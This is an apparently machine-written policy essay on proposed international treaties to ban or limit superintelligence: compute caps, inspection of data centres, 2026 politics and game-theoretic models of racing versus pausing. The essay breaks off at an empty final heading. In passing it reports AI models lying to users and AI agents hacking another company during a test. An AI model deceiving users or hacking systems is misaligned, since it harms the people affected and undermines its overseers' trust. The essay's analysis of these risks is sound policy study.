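# The economic and political effects of an international treaty on superintelligence

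## What the proposed treaties would forbid and permit

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several of the largest AI companies say they are trying. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties under which states would ban its development or allow it only under common rules. No such treaty exists, so any account of how one would affect companies and governments has to start with the drafts, especially with who could still build what. Some drafts would let companies keep selling their existing models, while others would make those models illegal.

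Companies train a modern AI model by running an enormous amount of data through a network of adjustable numbers, which an algorithm corrects again and again until the output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, which measures how fast the hardware calculates. Running a finished model for its users is called inference.

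An AI chip is a processor specialised for this kind of arithmetic, and a cluster is a group of AI chips with links fast enough for them to work on one job. Chips are usually compared with the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, need thousands of such chips.

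### The MIRI draft

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, published a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues envision the United States and China founding the agreement and other states joining later. They propose a moratorium, a ban that lasts until certain conditions hold. One condition they suggest is that the research field has a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment (making an AI pursue what people want it to). They think this could take decades.

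The core of the text is a scale of training compute.

| Size of the training run | What member states may allow | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may train, without notice | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Training with prior approval and monitoring | Up to two years on the same 16 chips |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | No training, apart from authorised exceptions | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 |
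| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | No training | The model itself stays in use |

Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses, but they deliberately put the training cap below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms. The margin is wide. MIRI's *Summary* counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the earliest being GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A newcomer in a member state could not lawfully use even a tenth of the compute that went into training GPT-4, although newer methods would let it get more out of each operation than OpenAI did.

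Before starting, a developer in the middle band must report all its training code and data and estimate how much compute it will use. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be on site and approve in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body serving the member states can request copies of the model during training and order a pause. At least one foreign government therefore inspects a start-up's methods before the start-up has a product to sell.

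The restrictions only work if someone knows where the chips are, so each state has 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that much hardware, though a well-funded university lab might. The limit is based on how long a cluster would take to reach the treaty's compute thresholds. At half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they pass 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore pass the lower threshold undetected, but would find the upper one hardly worth the wait.

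Private owners keep their chips. Large data centres stay where they are and admit inspectors, while the owner of a small cluster may have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Factories may keep making AI chips if inspectors can track the output, and the council of founding states may limit how many the world makes in a year. Member states can normally sell chips to each other, but they do not sell them to holdouts, the states that stay outside the treaty.

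Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers get round a cap on computation. The restricted topics are improved methods for training general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which work on each topic states must monitor and which they must prohibit. The chip restrictions would also affect chip companies such as Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia could continue to sell its present chips but might lose the right to develop faster ones.

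The treaty would still let companies run models they trained above the cap before it took effect, so ChatGPT users would keep the product but stop getting better versions. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or industrial automation would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities, and the technical body could let a self-driving or medical project exceed the cap under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would forgo benefits from better AI, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

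The permission to run existing models is now the most outdated of these terms. It rests on a judgment from August 2025 that running the models of that time would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues thought that once running a model could do that, or could cause a catastrophe, states would have to control inference as well as training, which requires far more intrusive inspection. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks, as Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A treaty that took effect now would leave much stronger models in private hands than the drafters had in mind, so its members would have to inspect more closely or withdraw some products from sale.

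### Three other designs

Three years earlier, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, had drafted a treaty with graded compute thresholds in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). States would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, including military ones. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, each state would regulate its own developers, who would have to show that they follow rules on areas such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. Human-level AI and superintelligence would be illegal at any amount of compute.

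Miotti's cap is nominally the same as MIRI's, although the two differ slightly because Miotti counts 32-bit operations and Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents. But the economic effects would be nearly opposite. The MIRI draft lets the owners of existing large models keep earning from them while nobody else may train a rival. Miotti's draft bans possessing or using any system above the cap, with no exception for existing systems. Read literally, it would require OpenAI to shut down GPT-4 and every other company to shut down any model it has trained on that scale. Small developers would fare better under Miotti's draft in some respects. They would answer only to their own government, and he did not ban research into algorithms, although regulation would begin at a tenth of MIRI's compute level. He expected a yearly conference in Geneva to lower the thresholds as algorithms improved.

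Licensed development has no fixed ceiling, and a company may build whatever a public authority has licensed it to build. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, asked for something like this in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) wanted every country to make companies guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, once before development and again before release, and to bar companies that cannot comply from its market. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Licences can also cover hardware, and Al Ramiah and colleagues list chip licensing among the ways to enforce a pause.

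A treaty on this model would bind states to a common licensing standard, and any company that met it could develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. If that is true, the treaty's effect would depend on how strictly the licensing authority interpreted the word "guarantee". A strict interpretation would rule out all frontier licences, which would amount to a ban, while a loose one would leave the race much as it is, with more paperwork and perhaps fewer entrants.

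The remaining design is a joint project, a single AI development programme that several states run or supervise together. Scher and colleagues mention it both as an alternative to a halt and as something that might follow one, when a globally monitored project could proceed with caution. Miotti's 2023 text proposes that states negotiate an international agency to do its own research on highly powerful systems. States could lift the cap once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Under such a scheme, private companies would no longer develop the most advanced AI, and the member states would own it jointly. Both texts leave open whether companies would supply chips and staff to the project or only sell smaller models of their own.

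### Banning something nobody has built

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, thinks the idea of a ban is confused. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply in Persuasion to Miotti's 2026 article, he argues that states cannot ban something that does not exist and that nobody can identify. He says no test can distinguish a superintelligent system from a current one, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that leads elsewhere. An effective ban would therefore have to stop all related research and take the leading models off the market. Kaplan adds that data centres have many uses, and a satellite picture of one does not show whether it trains AI, mines bitcoin or streams films.

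The drafters accept much of the point about definitions and work around it. Scher and colleagues legally define ASI as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would not need to apply that definition, because a companion clause has states presume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors would check inputs such as computing operations, chips and training methods. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit inputs because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody has thought of, whereas anyone with access can count operations.

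Arms control offers some precedent for such limits. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, using test yield as a measurable proxy for the larger warheads they wanted to hinder.

Kaplan's remark about satellites is a stronger objection to Miotti's article, which relies on satellite imagery, than to the MIRI draft, in which Scher and colleagues call for inspectors inside data centres. They also point out that AI chips have unusually large high-bandwidth memory, and that training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much faster links between chips than inference does. A data centre with slow links can run models for customers but can hardly train a large one.

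Kaplan does seem to be right, though, about how much a ban would block. A limit on inputs also forbids models that nobody would call superintelligent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times MIRI's cap. For general-purpose AI, the restrictions on research come fairly close to the "all related research" that he warned about. The treaties avoid vagueness by forbidding much more than superintelligence, and most of their economic effects come from that breadth.

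In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban that defines forbidden AI by its capabilities. It would cover AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the models of 2025 already lied to their users, so a strict reading of the bill could outlaw products now on sale.

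### Where politics stood in late 2026

Political support for limits like those in the drafts has grown since 2023. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Miotti notes that the signers include Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, who disagree on most other issues. He also counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of extinction and want binding limits.

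When the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in issuing a declaration that humans must keep control of AI, as Aguirre notes. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Less than an hour later, Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, as Borenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted a single set of global principles and standards. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test that summer. The declaration and these requests fall well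 short of a cap on training, and the United States, whose president rejected international control, is one of the two countries that MIRI's draft cannot do without.

By the end of that week the same president had agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue may cover AI of any kind, because the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel does not by itself limit training, but MIRI lists secure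 channels between American and Chinese officials as an early stage on the way to a treaty, before advance notice of large training runs and well before negotiated limits.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September that would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Burnham to back it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government does not support the bill, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru also took demands for domestic limits and an international agreement to a Commons debate in October, according to Mansfield (2026), *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.

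The Sanders–Casar bill is the harshest of these texts. It carries prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026), and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had issued safety rules. A national licensing system would follow, in which companies would submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release. The department would also have to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

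### A continued race and national regulation alone

A treaty's effects depend on what would happen without one, and there are two realistic possibilities. The first is a continued race, in which states and companies develop AI as fast as they can for fear of being overtaken. Trump described this world approvingly at the UN, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In such a race, a developer is limited only by its money, its chips and whatever caution it chooses to exercise.

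Under national regulation alone, some states restrict the companies in their jurisdiction while nothing binds the others. Casar said that some critics, a few of them in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The reason is that developers elsewhere could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expected a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, to last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did. These are rough guesses, but they show why a national law and a treaty with identical wording could have very different consequences.

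In practice, governments mix the two. According to Miotti, in the first half of 2026 the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release and also used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to disable both. So even without a treaty, one government acting alone under its own law can cut off the rest of the world's access to the best AI.

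## When two rival powers prefer a treaty to a race

The usual objection to a pause in AI development is that China would carry on. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raised it in October 2025, the month the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. He pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. A moratorium, Pethokoukis wrote, would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line and tests it with a formal model.

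The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, takes the same view. Daniel Castro, now its president, argued in ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) says the Sanders–Casar bill would "hand China a strategic advantage" and leave the underlying risks in place.

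This is a good objection to a ban by the United States alone. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty, expected a lone American pause to gain only months. But a treaty would bind China too, so the objection must also assume that China would sign and then cheat, or that it would expect the United States to cheat and so cheat first.

Two states deciding whether to pause or race may face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather see both pause than both race, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing beats a rival that pauses and avoids defeat by one that races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had paused. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. If the dilemma describes AI correctly, a treaty fails as soon as one side thinks it can cheat undetected.

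*The Selfish Moratorium*, a paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, points out that the argument for racing assumes losing control of a superintelligence would harm a state less than winning the race would benefit it. A superintelligence outside human control would threaten its developer as much as anyone else, so building it first would not put a country out of danger. People who favour racing often compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb for fear that Germany would do so first. But the bomb threatened the people it fell on, and its makers understood quite precisely how it would work.

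### A model with a price on disaster

Roussel and colleagues give that danger a price and ask when two self-interested states would still race. One state is the frontrunner and the other the laggard. Each chooses once, and the result depends on five quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. At zero the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
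- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both states pay it, whoever built the system, and it may be larger than 1.
- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead counts.
- s is the safety level. A state that pauses has s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, which means that if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control.

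When both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the two are level. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Dropping safety therefore buys speed, and it buys more when the path to superintelligence is clear. The expected payoff of state i against state j is:

P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C]

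The left half covers victory, where the winner gets 1 if it keeps control and loses C if it does not. The right half covers defeat, where the loser gets 1 − W or loses C, depending on how careful the winner was.

Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives the lowest C at which a state would pause. There are four such thresholds, because each of the two states may face a rival that pauses or one that races. The numbers below are for s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, so B = 1.5.

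| Who decides, and against what | Pause if C is at least | Level rivals (Δ = 0) | Clear lead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, rival pauses | W(1 − e^−B)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.6 | Any C |
| Laggard, rival pauses | W(1 − e^−B)P/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Frontrunner, rival races | sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, rival races | sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.9 | 16.4 |

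If two evenly matched rivals both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that cheats raises its chance of winning to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in disaster. Cheating is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win. That falls below 0.5 once C passes about 1.6, so neither side then gains by breaking a mutual pause. Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify, because it cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and the rival's wins still carry a 15% risk of disaster. It is better than racing only when C is above about 8.9.

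The number 1.6 means that at W = 1, where defeat is worth zero, the fall from defeat to catastrophe has to be 1.6 times as large as the fall from victory to defeat for a power to prefer a treaty. Not every official would think catastrophe is that much worse than defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Someone who thinks a world under the rival's control is as bad as extinction has a C of zero, and in this model would always race against a level rival.

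Both thresholds fall if the loser keeps something. At W = 0.7 a safe loser gets 0.3, and the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, because each power gains less by cheating and loses less if the other cheats. A treaty would therefore be easier to keep if it guaranteed both powers some of the benefits of whatever AI they eventually allowed.

The table also contains all four of the outcomes that Roussel and colleagues distinguish. When the rivals are level and C is below 1.6, the only stable outcome is that both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust problem, because a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. Above 8.9 both pause without needing assurance. The fourth outcome, in which only the laggard races, appears when one side is clearly ahead. At Δ = 0.2 the frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both behave alike,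 so it has little reason to take risks, and once C passes 1.4 it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because the frontrunner's caution gives it its only chance to overtake.

Winning a big lead over China before negotiating would make a treaty harder to reach, because the lead raises the level of fear (C) at which the laggard will agree to stop from 1.6 to 3.6. Above that level, trust is no longer a problem, because the laggard knows that the frontrunner does not want to race. A treaty between equals is possible at a lower level of fear but needs more verification.

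Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also favors a pause, because cutting corners is then a poor way to get there first. When σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, evenly matched rivals keep a mutual pause once C reaches 0.8. Once C reaches 2.2, each does better by pausing even if the other doesn't. In 2026 the more important implication is that the temptation to race grows as the route to superintelligence becomes clearer.

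### Pausing and banning are different choices

The paper's "moratorium" is milder than what most of the draft treaties propose. In the model, a mutual pause doesn't change either side's chance of winning. Both states still work toward superintelligence, slowly and with perfect safety, and one of them still wins. Under the MIRI draft, nobody would build superintelligence, possibly for decades.

Roussel and colleagues do not work out that case, but their numbers are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose both states really stop, and each values the continuing status quo at v, on the scale where a safe win is 1. A state that cheats after its rival has stopped is sure to win, so cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. The ban then holds if C is at least (0.85 − v)/0.15. This threshold is 1 for a state that is fairly content with the world as it is (v = 0.7), 2.3 for a state with v = 0.5, and 5.7 for a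 state that thinks the status quo is no better than defeat. A long ban may therefore be easier or harder to keep than the pause in the paper, depending largely on how satisfied each government is with a world without superintelligence. A government that counts on AI to revive its economic growth will find a ban hard to accept even if it takes the danger seriously.

The 15% risk is also weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction are around 5%. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The 15% figure is a choice somewhere in the middle of these numbers and cannot be derived from them. The respondents were also judging the arrival of advanced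 AI in general, whereas the model requires the extra risk that a state takes on by racing.

In this model, a more dangerous race makes a mutual pause easier to keep but a lone pause harder to justify. At a 5% risk, evenly matched rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 will keep a mutual pause if C is at least 2.9, and pausing alone is worthwhile if C is at least 5.2. At a 30% risk, these thresholds are 0.6 and 21. The thresholds move in opposite directions because speed comes only from dropping safety, so a rival that accepts a 30% risk is also moving very fast.

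The game also has only one move, whereas real states would watch each other and react. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a version with many moves, pausing would make sense until a state stood to gain more from getting ahead of its rival than from further safety work. A pause could then collapse near the end, when it mattered most. The researchers also expect that having more than two players would narrow the conditions under which a pause makes sense, and coalitions of many states have further problems.

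The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, which no government is. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American ruling party, which faces a presidential election every four years and may put a quick win ahead of the country's long-term interest. A treaty that benefits the United States over thirty years can still be bad for the president who has to sign it. The model also ends once one state succeeds, although the loser might well go on to build a second superintelligence with its own chance of disaster.

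There is little evidence on whether leaders' beliefs put C anywhere near the thresholds. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction from AI, and the government safety institutes that followed the first AI safety summit in November 2023. But C is a ratio, so it may not change if leaders come to think that superintelligence is both more dangerous and more valuable. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he places a high value on winning, and they see little sign that his administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest governments still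 expect more gain than loss.

Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Their affiliation is a reason to try other parameters before trusting the conclusion that a self-interested moratorium may be closer than people assume, though it does not affect the algebra, which follows from the payoffs.

### Why other models reach different answers

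Several other two-player models address the same question and seem to contradict each other. Some concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks. AGI is less capable than superintelligence, but the same reasoning applies because these models also assume a large reward for coming first. The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what a state gains by cheating when its rival keeps its word, and about whether one state's caution still reduces the danger when the other is racing.

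*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written at RAND, models two countries that each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both suffer damage c. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, that is, when the extra chance of coming first is worth more than the shared damage.

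If, for illustration, A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, two cautious countries each expect 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 8.4 − c, so it does better by cheating as long as c is below 2.4. If c is above 2.4, both countries prefer to stay cautious once both are, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which the difficulty is agreeing on the better of two stable outcomes.

So the RAND model supports Pethokoukis only when the prize is large and the shared danger small. But it is more pessimistic than the Leuven model in one respect, because a mutual race remains an equilibrium however large c grows. Both countries suffer c as soon as one accelerates, so a country that holds back while its rival races gives up its chance of the prize without avoiding c. In the Leuven model, a cautious state may still win, which leaves the world safe, so a large enough C can justify pausing alone.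 The RAND model's assumption is probably better for a close race and worse for a race with a strong leader.

The model also has a version with many rounds, in which both countries earn returns from ordinary progress until AGI arrives and ends the game, which may happen in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain if steady development earns more than sprinting and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the ordinary returns then make up most of what is at stake. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if it catches the other cheating. That threat only works if cheating can be detected, and it weakens as AGI gets closer, since there may be no later rounds in which to punish anyone. By this logic, a treaty signed ten years before AGI is more likely to hold than one signed a year before.

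*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, reaches a harsher result by letting the United States and China sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come out of an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which can help in the game of Abraham and colleagues. Cooperation becomes possible only when the players care about more than growth and power, because Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

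The case for a treaty looks strongest in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The paper starts from two beliefs held by people who want to race, that superintelligence would let the first state to build it dominate all others and that states are rational and put survival first. It argues that, if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous for its likely winner. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack the data centres before the project is finished. AI that improves fast enough to overwhelm a nuclear power is also the kind most likely to escape control. Whoever runs the system would also hold more power at home than any constitution can check.

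Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to restrain itself if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1 to each. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification does not need to be close to perfect.

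The size of that gap strongly affects how sure each state must be that the other is pausing. The Leuven payoffs allow the same calculation. With level rivals, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each state has to be about 79% sure at C = 2, just above the threshold, but only 48% sure at C = 3 and 20% sure at C = 5. Governments that are barely convinced of the danger would therefore need excellent inspection, while satellites and some informers could be enough for governments that are very frightened of it.

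Katzke and Futerman get their large gap by assuming that states seek security and that a secure state gains little by dominating the world. In the rough formula for a ban, that means v is close to 1. Any v above 0.85 keeps the ban stable even for a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction, because a 15% risk of ruin outweighs a small improvement. A government that wants to lead the world for its own sake has a lower v, which can turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

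Katzke and Futerman give an example of how even a state seeking security may build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States builds. To change that decision, a treaty only has to bring the 20% below 10%, not to zero. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when the companies that say they are trying to build superintelligence also sell their most capable models to the public. They acknowledge that training spread over many sites, or much better algorithms, would make such projects harder to control.

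### The race that fear cannot stop

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the most disturbing result, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to when rivals deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of building it, π the chance that it stays under control, D the cost of ruin to each side and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The two payoffs are:

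Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. Both payoffs include the term (1 − π)D, so it cancels, and the state deploys once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D. But deployment is worth its risk only when the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires that V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, in which each state deploys a system that it expects to do more harm than good.

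If I = 1, π = 0.85 and the follower gets nothing, a state deploys once AGI is worth 1.2. If the loss from ruin is 10, deployment makes sense only once AGI is worth 2.9. Raising the loss to 100 lifts that threshold to 18.8, but the state still deploys at 1.2. Greater fear of ruin therefore widens the suicide region, where states deploy even though it doesn't make sense, without slowing the race. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that does not launch a first strike normally avoids the war.

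The cost of ruin cancels in Tan's game because, when a state waits, its rival deploys with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. This describes a race already under way without any agreement. If a treaty gives a state good reason to think that its rival will wait too, waiting is worth zero instead of −(1 − π)D, the cost of ruin no longer cancels, and the state deploys only when the expected value of doing so is positive. Tan's result is therefore strong evidence, within the model, against relying on fear of disaster or on one state pausing alone, but much weaker evidence against a treaty with inspections.

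Tan expects little from voluntary pause agreements because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He thinks reliable monitoring would ease tensions in the early years, when each side can see that the other is far from success. Near the end it could backfire, because a state that sees its rival close to success may deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. He proposes sharing the prize. If the follower gets half, the incentive to deploy first disappears. In the example, if ruin means a loss of 10, a share of 37.5% would be enough to delay deployment until it benefits the two states jointly. If the loss is 100, the share would need to be about 48%. He also considers making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. To work on its own, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that ruin would cause one side, which Tan admits nobody could pay.

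Things get worse if each side trusts its own engineers more than the other's. Suppose a state gives itself an 85% chance of keeping control and its rival 75%, and counts ruin as a loss of 10 and building as a cost of 1. The value superintelligence must have for the state to prefer deploying to waiting then drops to zero. The people most afraid of disaster have the most reason to hurry if they believe their side is the more careful one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in 2024 when he urged the United States to build up a lead and use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not start a war to stop the project and an American government would use the lead that way.

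### Whether China is racing

In all these models, each government has a reason to care whether the other is already racing. For evenly matched rivals in the Leuven model, the American threshold is 1.6 if China holds back and 8.9 if it races. Many people in Washington assume that China is already racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

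Rendall and colleagues think the story of a race has so far come largely from Americans. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they see no public sign, in what China says or does, that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies, which have a commercial interest, do much of the lobbying. Even the United States has not raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

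This evidence is limited. We can learn little about a secret programme from public statements, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide data centres of the necessary size. Wu's plan shows that at least one large Chinese company is aiming for superintelligence, and a company's roadmap can quickly become national policy. A country can also stay close behind the leader without racing and then sprint. Still, the evidence makes Pethokoukis's objection less certain, because the objection depends on China racing whatever the United States does, and nobody has shown that China would.

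Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to start one. This is a real danger in the trust problem, because a state that would rather pause will race once it expects the other to. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr likewise prefers mutual restraint and assurance to threats of preventive war.

As a first step, Rendall and colleagues want to bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. If a country finds a way to align AI, they also see a case for sharing it with rivals, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control. Sharing might build trust, but it could also weaken the case for a treaty by making a race safer and therefore more tempting to both governments.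 If shared methods cut the risk of racing from 15% to 5% without slowing anyone down, evenly matched rivals in the Leuven model would need a C of 6.8 instead of 1.6 to keep a mutual pause.

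## How a treaty among some states grows or falls apart

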